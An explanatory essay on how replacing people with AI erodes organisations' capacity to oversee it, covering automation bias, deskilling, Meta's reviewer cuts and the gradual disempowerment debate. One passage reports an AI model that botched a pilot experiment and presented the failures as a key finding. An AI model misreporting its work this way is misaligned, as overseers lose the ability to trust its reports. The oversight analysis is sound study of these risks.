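A monopolist bears all of its lost sales itself, so the model predicts no excess displacement. But the model treats each firm as a single decision-maker, which leaves out decisions that departments make separately. A monopolist's legal, accounting and engineering departments could each replace the people who used to check one another's work, and the firm could end up with the same problem as the university. A competitive firm with separate departmental budgets could have this problem as well as the one the model predicts.

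In the layoff model, employers lose income because workers have less to spend. This problem applied only slightly to casual hiring in universities. Adjuncts earned less than professors and so had less to spend, but universities get most of their income from students and governments.

### Drift or announced cuts

Many of the clearest cases of AI replacing people came from central decisions rather than separate local budget choices. In February 2026, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of those jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Salesforce, a business software company, replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who collected these examples from news reports, technology companies laid off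 more than 100,000 people in 2025, and AI was cited as a main reason in over half the cases.

These stated reasons may exaggerate the part AI played. A chief executive who hired too many people a few years ago may prefer to attribute layoffs to new technology. But even if AI was partly an excuse at Block, the cut was still a deliberate decision from the top, and everyone could see how large it was. When universities replaced professors with adjuncts, there was no such decision and no single cut for people to see.

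Announced cuts are also much easier to find. A company that dismisses 4,000 people makes the news. If 400 managers each leave ten vacancies unfilled, the effect on employment is the same, but it probably goes unreported. Published examples would therefore lean towards central decisions even if local ones were more common.

The junior hiring studies help with part of this problem, because they can detect job losses that nobody announced. They show that displacement can come through attrition, but they don't show who made the decisions. Lichtinger and Hosseini's data would show much the same slowdown in junior hiring whether hundreds of team leaders separately found that AI could do a beginner's work or a finance director froze junior recruitment across the company.

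There is more evidence so far of announced, centrally planned replacement than of local drift. In the Block, Salesforce and Maestro cases, identifiable leaders made the decisions. The case for drift rests mainly on anonymous accounts from a couple of hundred teachers, a survey in which few provosts reported an AI strategy, and hiring data that fit either explanation. This evidence makes drift plausible, especially in universities, but nobody has yet documented it as thoroughly as Cross and Goldenberg documented casual hiring.

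Firms' vacancy records could settle much of this. If the route is drift, the records will show that teams withdrew or delayed hiring requests at different times and for their own reasons, with no common instruction. If it is central policy, they will show head office responding to requests with the same refusal or the same question about AI. The two could also be mixed. For example, a chief executive could tell every manager to try AI before asking for a new hire, but never add up the jobs that disappeared. The pressure to use AI would then be deliberate, but nobody would have decided how many jobs to cut.

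## Does replacing people weaken the ability to oversee AI?

Someone still has to check what the AI does, whether one finance director or hundreds of team leaders decide to replace people with it. An organisation's oversight capacity is the people, skill, time and authority it has to check work and to stop or correct it. Cost decisions can reduce all four even while a rule still requires a person to review every case.

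### How a review rule can outlast the reviewers

| Part of oversight capacity | A cost decision that reduces it | What still looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| People | A team doesn't replace reviewers who leave | A person signs off every case |
| Skill | A firm stops hiring juniors who would have become expert reviewers | The reviewers have the same job title |
| Time | AI lets a firm take on more cases with no extra reviewers | Every case reaches a reviewer |
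| Authority | A firm closes the team that could do the work by hand | The reviewers may still switch the AI off |

Suppose an insurer has ten reviewers who decide 400 claims a day. Each handles 40, which allows 12 minutes per claim in an eight-hour day. The insurer then has an AI system decide the claims first, cuts the team to two and takes on new business that raises the total to 1,200 claims a day. Each reviewer now has to approve 600 claims a day, at 48 seconds each.

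Each change alone would have had a smaller effect. Two reviewers with the old 400 claims would have had 2.4 minutes for each, and ten reviewers with 1,200 claims would have had 4 minutes. Together, the changes cut the time per claim to a fifteenth of what it had been. Different managers could easily have made them, with the claims department saving on salaries while the sales department brought in customers.

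The cuts also make it harder to stop the AI. Suppose the two reviewers discover that it is rejecting valid claims and have the authority to switch it off. Working by hand at 12 minutes per claim, they could decide 80 a day, and another 1,120 would pile up daily. The insurer would therefore have a strong reason to leave the faulty system running. The reviewers may also keep quiet if their contracts are up for renewal, as adjuncts may when they disagree with a dean.

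These figures are assumptions, and the AI might make fewer mistakes than the ten reviewers did. The insurer's loss depends partly on how well people catch an AI's mistakes.

### Reviewers who accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have found it in several uses of AI, including medical diagnosis, but its size varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

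*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half got its normal suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

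These doctors had about as much time per case as the insurer's original ten reviewers. They had also been trained and did not have to use the AI. So restoring the 12 minutes might not be enough to make the insurer's reviewers reliable. But the trial probably overstates how far the errors misled people, because the second group also received three fewer correct suggestions, and some of them may have scored lower for that reason.

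A comparison with doctors working unaided avoids this problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. The review adds that people defer to AI more when its output is hard to verify.

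People can accept more AI errors when flagging them creates extra work, even in simple tasks. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 Americans recruited online checked carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

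Many workplaces probably make it harder to correct a decision than to approve it. A reviewer can approve a claim with one click but may have to write a paragraph to overturn it. At 48 seconds per claim, writing two paragraphs could take as long as reviewing a dozen other claims. The experiment suggests that such reviewers would let more errors through, although its participants were not professional reviewers whose jobs depended on the work.

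The direct evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, concludes that the effect of time pressure on automation bias may depend on the task. But a reviewer who needs five minutes to read the medical records can't verify a claim in 48 seconds, however sceptical they are.

Academic peer review offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, which estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of its 2024 reviews. These reviews were slightly more lenient than other reviews of the same papers. Papers that received one were accepted 3.1 percentage points more often than similar papers that did not, and the difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers. The researchers had to infer who had used AI, and a more lenient review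 may sometimes be a fairer one. Still, the standard reviewers applied may have changed even though the conference continued to require that people review every paper.

An organisation could have trouble noticing such a change from its own records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a log of approvals and rejections cannot show whether an approval was careful or a rubber stamp. In the insurer's log, both would appear as an approved claim with a reviewer's name.

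### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Reviewers also need to be able to do the work themselves, or they may not recognise a mistake. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous).

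*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without AI in the three months after. The share of colonoscopies that detected an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six per 100 patients, with a margin of error from about 2 to 10.

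The comparison was observational, so AI may not have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists other possible explanations, including seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients and trends that had already begun. Adjusting for patients' characteristics did not remove the fall. According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had introduced AI, they assigned colonoscopies at random to be done with or without it, so doctors should not have been able to save it for difficult patients.

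The fall was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues took this as a sign that AI can affect even highly skilled doctors. The pattern could also be regression to the mean, because a centre that has an unusually good three months by luck will tend to do worse in the next three.

A larger study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

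| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the AI, but almost none of that gain remained after they stopped, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors showed no measurable gain or loss.

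The Norwegian results are precise enough to count against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, though the comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 31% after adjustment. In Norway, the margins of error allow for a fall of at most 24% in the odds of finding a polyp among experienced doctors and 21% among the others. The Norwegian doctors also went through the three phases in a fixed order, so improvement through ordinary practice could have hidden some loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

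Both findings may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. An organisation that uses AI every day is more like the Polish centres, and its staff might be out of practice when the system fails.

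But Pedersen and colleagues report that a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in unaided detection after doctors started using AI. The study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could have masked a loss. Nobody has published a randomised trial that settles the question. For now, the Polish result is a reason to measure unaided performance regularly, and experts quoted by The Decoder recommend regular practice without AI.

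### Fewer trainees now, fewer overseers later

An organisation can lose skill even if none of its current experts get worse. Junior accountants, programmers and doctors learn to recognise mistakes partly by doing routine work while someone senior checks it. If AI takes over that work and the organisation stops hiring juniors, the people who would have become its next senior checkers don't get that training.

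The effect takes years to appear. Suppose a firm has 50 senior staff and five leave each year. It hires five juniors a year, and each takes five years to become senior. If the firm stops hiring, the juniors it already has will replace the seniors who leave for the next five years. By then it will have saved money every year without losing expertise. After that, it will lose five seniors a year. Even if it starts hiring again as soon as it notices the first drop, the new recruits will need five years to become senior, by which time only 25 seniors will remain. Hiring five juniors a year will then only keep the number at 25, so the firm will have to hire more than five a year to get back to 50, and that will take longer still.

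The firm could hire experienced people from its competitors instead. This works only if the competitors are still training juniors, which costs them money and benefits whoever hires those people later, so each firm has a reason to leave training to others. The fall in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI after 2023 is too recent to have produced a shortage of seniors.

Some evidence suggests that training helps people resist wrong AI output. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which 20 radiology residents at two levels of training assessed written breast-imaging cases alongside AI estimates of risk. The more advanced residents had about 91% lower odds of automation bias. With only 20 participants, the true effect could be much smaller. The residents also read descriptions instead of looking at real images. Earlier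 research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly found that junior trainees and non-specialists more often agreed with incorrect AI output.

The Polish study covered only doctors who were already experts, so it can't show that AI harms beginners or that trainees must learn without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better than those trained conventionally. But six people are too few to settle the matter, and the less experienced doctors in Norway kept no clear benefit from using AI.

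Teaching with AI is also different from replacing trainees with it. The six doctors had training posts and examined real patients. A firm that gives its juniors' work to AI and hires no more juniors has nobody for the AI to teach, however good a tutor it is. No study has yet followed an organisation from a cut in junior hiring to a shortage of people who can check its AI, so the argument for this risk is based on what is known about expertise and on arithmetic.

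### Meta's risk reviewers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has cut human reviewers in two areas where their job was to prevent harm. The first is risk review, in which staff look for privacy, safety and security problems before the company launches or changes a product. OPB's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), an NPR report, cites current and former employees as saying that Meta has had to carry out privacy reviews since a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission.

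Internal Meta documents obtained by NPR described a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025). Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and still used human expertise for new and complex ones. A former executive told NPR that harmful side effects of product changes, or "negative externalities", were now "less likely to be prevented before they start causing problems". Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, thought some of the work could be streamlined but told NPR that reviews would suffer if Meta pushed this too far, as Fortune (2025) reported.

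In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk organisation. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports that AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and that people would still review high-risk or novel ones. In a memo quoted in Entrepreneur's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, the executive in charge, Michel Protti, wrote that automation had made compliance more accurate and reliable, and that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". The Week also cites reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing products.

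It matters who decides that an update is low-risk. If the AI or the product team gets this wrong, human reviewers may not see the update until a later audit, after users have been exposed to it. EPIC, an American privacy group, argues that AI can't make such judgements well, because reviewers need to understand who will use a product and in what circumstances.

Protti (2026) writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk reviews a year. In most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check it, and the goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". Protti says the program finds risks earlier and gives experts more time for difficult cases. Both benefits are plausible, but the article gives no error rates from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta's reviews have got better or worse.

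### Meta's content moderators

More is known about results in Meta's second area, content moderation. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move to more advanced AI over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that employ many of its moderators. It said it would deploy each system only once it consistently outperformed current methods. In early tests, one system caught twice as much sexual solicitation as human teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also argued that machines were better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic material, and using them does benefit the people who would otherwise look at it all day. People would still handle the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts.

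By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review work for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

In November, employees told The Guardian that layoffs had cut some moderation groups by half or two-thirds, leaving "skeleton teams". *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) summarises their complaints that the AI missed nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts, and that users had few ways to appeal. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) describes an employee who repeatedly tried to contact other teams about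 a problem and found that those teams no longer existed. Meta answered that users could appeal, and that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

Both accounts could be true, because an average can hide a group for which the AI does worse. Suppose people make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language. The AI makes mistakes on 8% of posts in the languages it handles well, which account for 90% of all posts, and on 15% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 8.7%, which is 13% lower than the human rate, yet it makes 50% more mistakes than people do in the other languages. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that does not show how accurate they are in each language, and the company did not break down the 13% figure by language.

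Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the 2025 rate. This is consistent with the employees' complaints but is weak evidence that AI caused the increase. The count depends on which cases reach the group, some of the takedowns may have been correct, and Meta began its rollout only in March.

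Other companies have made similar cuts. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that TikTok planned to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, mostly in trust and safety, while adopting new technology. TikTok also put hundreds of British moderators' jobs at risk in August 2025. The OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation* (2025) records safety concerns in that case but no reported harm from the AI.

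Meta's cuts were part of a wider plan that senior executives drew up in January 2026. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises a Reuters investigation into the plan. Many teams would have shrunk by as much as 60%, with small groups of highly skilled staff supervising AI agents. Meta abandoned the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology did not work as well as expected. These cases are therefore evidence of what can happen to human review when a company replaces reviewers, but not that it happens through uncoordinated budget decisions.

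### When fewer people can oversee more

Human review also has a poor record, and it doesn't always improve the result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to an AI model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. If an AI is that much better, a reviewer who overrules it will often be wrong, and an organisation might make fewer mistakes with less human review.

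AI can also help experts find things they would have missed. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, AI has consistently raised adenoma detection during colonoscopy in randomised trials, although doctors using it also removed 39% more of a kind of polyp that is usually harmless. AI can do some of the checking itself. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI model evaluated answers to patients' questions about surgery, and its ratings came close to those of doctors.

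In the insurance example, the two reviewers might therefore catch more errors if a second AI system chose which claims they checked. Suppose the first AI gets 5% of the 1,200 claims wrong, or 60 a day. The reviewers have time to check 80 claims properly, at 12 minutes each. If they choose these at random, they will see about four of the errors. If the second system picks the 80 claims most likely to be wrong, and these include 45 of the errors, the reviewers can catch most of the errors without rushing. If they instead spent 48 seconds on every claim, they would have to spot three quarters of the errors to do as well.

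This works only if the second system makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it normally catches 90% of errors. If its mistakes are independent, it will miss 6 of the 60. But if neither system can recognise half of the errors, the second will miss all 30 of those and 3 of the others. The reviewers would then spend their day on the 27 it caught and might conclude that the AI was doing well. To find the errors that both systems miss, they would have to spend some of their time checking claims that neither system had flagged.

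The output also has to be easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that found an AI's explanation of its answer can make people rely on it too much, but helps when checking the answer is much easier than working it out from scratch. For example, a reviewer can quickly confirm a claim's date if the AI links to the right page of the policy. Software is harder to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a study of an AI coding agent whose human supervisors could see only what the program produced. The agent never completed a full task successfully because the faults were in code the supervisors couldn't see, so more time to check the output would probably not have helped them much.

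*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on AI if they have to decide before they see its recommendation. Deciding first takes almost as long as doing the work without AI, but an organisation can do this for a sample of cases if it keeps some of the experts whose time the AI has freed. If it has already removed their salaries from the budget, the remaining reviewers will probably have to start from the AI's answer.

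Keeping some experts also lets a company check whether the AI is still better than people. Meta's condition that each system must outperform current methods is sensible, but the first comparison is the easiest because the human reviewers are still there. A year later, the content will have changed and many of those reviewers may have left. To check the condition again, the company will need people who can judge difficult posts without the AI, in every language it covers.

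## How far does the university case carry over to AI?

Customers, regulators and courts may still correct a company that has lost the people who could check its AI. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that these outside checks could weaken too, as AI replaces people throughout the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The history of casual teaching supports some of its steps but can't test the most important one.

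### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states mostly give people roughly what they want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need human work and thought to function, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than people's deliberate efforts, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

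Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending now makes up about 70%. Businesses sell people coffee because people have money, mostly from their work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, less money will go to workers, and businesses will have less reason to make what workers want. Competition pushes firms to hand work to AI, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, making it more likely that AI will be needed.

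The loss could be relative or absolute. People might grow richer through shares or state payments while directing a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities.

Ideas have also depended on people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. This limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems write, recommend and pass on most of what people read, a harmful idea could spread even if its human followers did badly.

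Governments similarly need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, and their citizens tend to have less say. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. If AI also did the work of the police and the army, fewer people could refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a healthy state tried to rescue a failing economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them. Meanwhile, companies that had grown rich from AI could spend some of their wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Losses in the economy, culture and the state would therefore reinforce one another until people could no longer reverse them. People and institutions would bring this about by following their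 local incentives, without any AI having to seize power.

### Which steps the university record supports

A commenter on the LessWrong post presenting *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. In the paper, Kulveit and colleagues call for studies of similar dynamics in past technological transitions. Casual teaching was not a new technology, but its history can provide some of the missing evidence.

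The university case fits the claim about local incentives best. At ten elite universities, separate decisions produced a level of casual teaching that apparently nobody had chosen, although scholars dispute how far this was true elsewhere. Feedback was weak, because a chair could easily fail to notice that six students a year didn't go on to a second course. Returning to full-time teaching was also expensive. California's community colleges would need about $400 million a year to reach their goal for full-time teaching, although each part-time hire that moved them away from it had saved money.

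Universities never stopped needing teachers. American colleges added nearly 200,000 teaching posts between 2002 and 2023. Many teachers lost job security and a say in how their college was run, but people still did the teaching. The university case therefore can't show what happens when an institution no longer needs people's work, which is the central step in the argument about AI. It also can't show whether losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.

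Colleges depend heavily on part-time teachers, who hold nearly half of all teaching posts. Yet most of these teachers have contracts of less than a year, and few institutions let them serve in governance. A college can need part-timers as a group and still ignore each of them, because it can replace any one of them. This complicates the central step in one respect, since being needed seems to give people influence only if they are hard to replace individually or can stop work together. That is a reason for concern about AI, which could make individual workers easy to replace long before it makes human work unnecessary.

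The record also offers little evidence that the loss is irreversible. The share of British academic staff on permanent contracts has risen recently, and American colleges added tenure-track posts in 2025. But these institutions had many qualified people to hire. Employers would have fewer if they stopped training beginners because AI did the beginners' work.

### Who ends up with the power?

Hearn and Deupree describe control over vacant posts moving up from professors to deans and provosts. This pattern fits the main objection to the hypothesis better than the hypothesis itself. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that the scenarios are convincing only if the AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what people want, or if a small group of people ends up with most of the power.

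The economic part of the objection is that someone has to own the machines, so if people no longer earn wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are also people and can have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it heavily. Most people might lose nearly all their influence, but heads of government and of AI companies would keep theirs, and honest AI advisers would warn them of threats to their position. The critique's rough guess is that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

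Defenders of the hypothesis answer that people can keep formal control while losing real control. Britain collects its taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. An AI system that faithfully served a ministry might likewise protect the ministry's interests, regardless of what the minister wanted. The example is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution. *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up that defends the paper, says that readers often reduce the argument to a more familiar story about AI.

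The critique also argues that a gradual harm gives people time to understand it and respond. Universities had plenty of time, but the contingent share kept rising for decades after the AAUP published a report on part-time faculty in 1980. However, casual hiring never threatened the presidents and trustees who could have stopped it. As the critique points out, a harm that threatened everyone would give everyone a very strong reason to act.

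### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios make society far too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include the feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out the feedback that could slow it. The missing mechanisms include:

- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. People who expect AI to take their jobs might act before it has taken many.
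- **Organised opposition.** English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–12, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Groups whose income depends on AI could organise to defend it, so the result might be open conflict.
- **Lock-in.** Early choices can be hard to undo. A British law of 1846 settled which railway gauge the country would use, and today's decisions about how to train and release AI could have similarly lasting effects.
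- **Differences between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so AI is unlikely to spread through them in the same way.
- **Personal relationships.** Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that AI limits their freedom and resist it.

Jedlička's new term, "social singularity", builds on "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI advances so far that it transforms society. A social singularity is an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. It could happen before the technological singularity, and might even prevent it.

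The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, but they expect AI to make these tactics less effective. The disagreement is about whether opposition would be strong enough and come early enough. Jedlička concedes that gradual drift could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and does not offer a full method for working out when each mechanism would prevail.

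Universities provide evidence for both sides. Casual hiring developed differently in Britain, Australia and the United States, as Jedlička would expect. Organised teachers sometimes reversed it, as the faculty union did at Western Michigan University. Nationally, though, the share of contingent faculty kept rising despite decades of reports, resolutions and union campaigns.

Universities' shift to casual teaching was quiet partly because attrition gives opponents little to rally around. AI may provoke more resistance because people already expect it to replace them, and because a company that announces thousands of layoffs gives them something specific to oppose. If AI mostly leads employers to leave vacancies unfilled, the response will probably be closer to the muted one that met casual hiring.

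### Policy myopia

Institutions might also lose the ability to respond because they are always dealing with something more urgent. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) uses "policy myopia" to mean the tendency to put visible crises ahead of less visible long-term risks. Sahoo imagines governments that rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

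Sahoo describes three mechanisms. AI systems that select information because it holds attention push governments towards short-term, emotional issues. Agencies then move money and analysts from prevention to emergencies, and the experts in prevention leave. Finally, the AI keeps pursuing goals that people set years earlier, and too few experts remain to challenge those goals.

University hiring had a milder version of the second mechanism. Even without AI or public outrage, more than half of the deans in Kezar and Gehrke's survey had little or no time to reflect before hiring, and the remaining professors had more committee work to share.

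Sahoo also gives a mathematical model of how an institution loses its capacity to make its own decisions:

*C*(next year) = *C*(this year) × (1 − *δD* − *αU*)

Here *C* is the capacity of people in the institution to question and change what the AI recommends. *D* is the share of decisions they leave to AI, and *U* is 1 if their capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. An institution that leaves everything to AI therefore loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, and half of its initial capacity in under four years.

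With these values, Sahoo's simulation reaches a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Other values give 8 to 50 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as a formal way to contest the AI's decisions, delay that point but don't prevent it.

This result is much less informative than it looks, because the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Any institution in the model that keeps delegating to AI keeps losing capacity, whichever positive values Sahoo chooses. In real universities, the tenured and tenure-track share of teaching posts fell by an average of about 1.4% a year between 1987 and 2023. At that rate it would take nearly 50 years to halve, and by 2023 the decline had almost stopped. The comparison shows that a real institution can decline slowly and then level off, although a share of posts is not the same as decision-making capacity.

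The paper's evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007, or 86% of all federal spending, to $92 billion in 2024. The 2007 figures imply a total federal budget of about $174 billion, but it was actually over $2.7 trillion. Sahoo also cites a paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* to support a claim that unused skills decline by 10–20% a month. Sahoo acknowledges that the parameters are uncertain and that the test covers only one country. Sahoo's paper describes a plausible way for institutions to lose expertise, but its dates shouldn't be treated as forecasts.

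### How an AI system differs from an adjunct

| | Adjunct | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting | Can object, but may lose the next contract | May refuse or raise a problem, within limits set by its supplier and user |
| Organising and voting | Can join a union, and at some colleges can vote in governance | Can do neither |
| Promotion | Can sometimes move into a full-time or permanent post | A newer version replaces it |
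| Spread | Departments hire people one at a time | An organisation can run many copies at once |
| Source | Many individuals | A few companies supply the leading systems |
| Improvement | Each person gains experience separately | A new version can improve the work everywhere |

Casual hiring created a large group of people with a reason to oppose it. Lecturers at the University of California formed a union and won longer contracts. An organisation that gives the same work to AI has no such group on its staff, so AI removes one of the few forces that sometimes reversed casualization.

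AI can also spread much faster than adjunct teaching did. Universities mostly had to wait for professors to leave, and they had to find and hire each adjunct. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Epoch AI also estimates an upper bound of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

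Relying on a few suppliers makes departments more likely to make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 40 departments each employ their own grader, and each grader has a 5% chance of misreading a new marking rule. On average, two departments will get it wrong. If all 40 use the same AI system, with the same 5% chance of misreading the rule, usually none will get it wrong. But one time in twenty, all 40 will make the same mistake, and no department's results will differ enough to alert the others.

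In other ways, AI is easier to control than casual hiring because it comes from only a few suppliers. Once a university discovers the mistake, it can correct it for every department at once. A provost may have trouble counting lecturers hired under a dozen different job titles but can easily look up the university's AI contracts, although these won't show what teachers do with their own chatbots. Jedlička thinks a handful of corporations control leading AI research, which gives a government fewer organisations to regulate but also gives those companies more influence over the government.

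It is also easier to cancel an AI subscription than to dismiss a tenured professor. But cancelling it doesn't bring back the people who used to do the work, so the organisation may keep paying for a system it no longer trusts.

### Quality as a brake

An organisation has less reason to replace people with AI if the AI does the job badly. Epoch AI tested how well AI could do its own staff's work by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best models in that October report, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

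In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A human employee who handed in work like that would have had to revise it. In general, the AI did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding than at tasks that required judgement.

Newer models also fell short in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard for Epoch's employees on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of general capability, so a high benchmark score doesn't yet mean a model can do this work to a professional standard.

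Epoch had already dropped chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that work. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore applies only to the remaining tasks.

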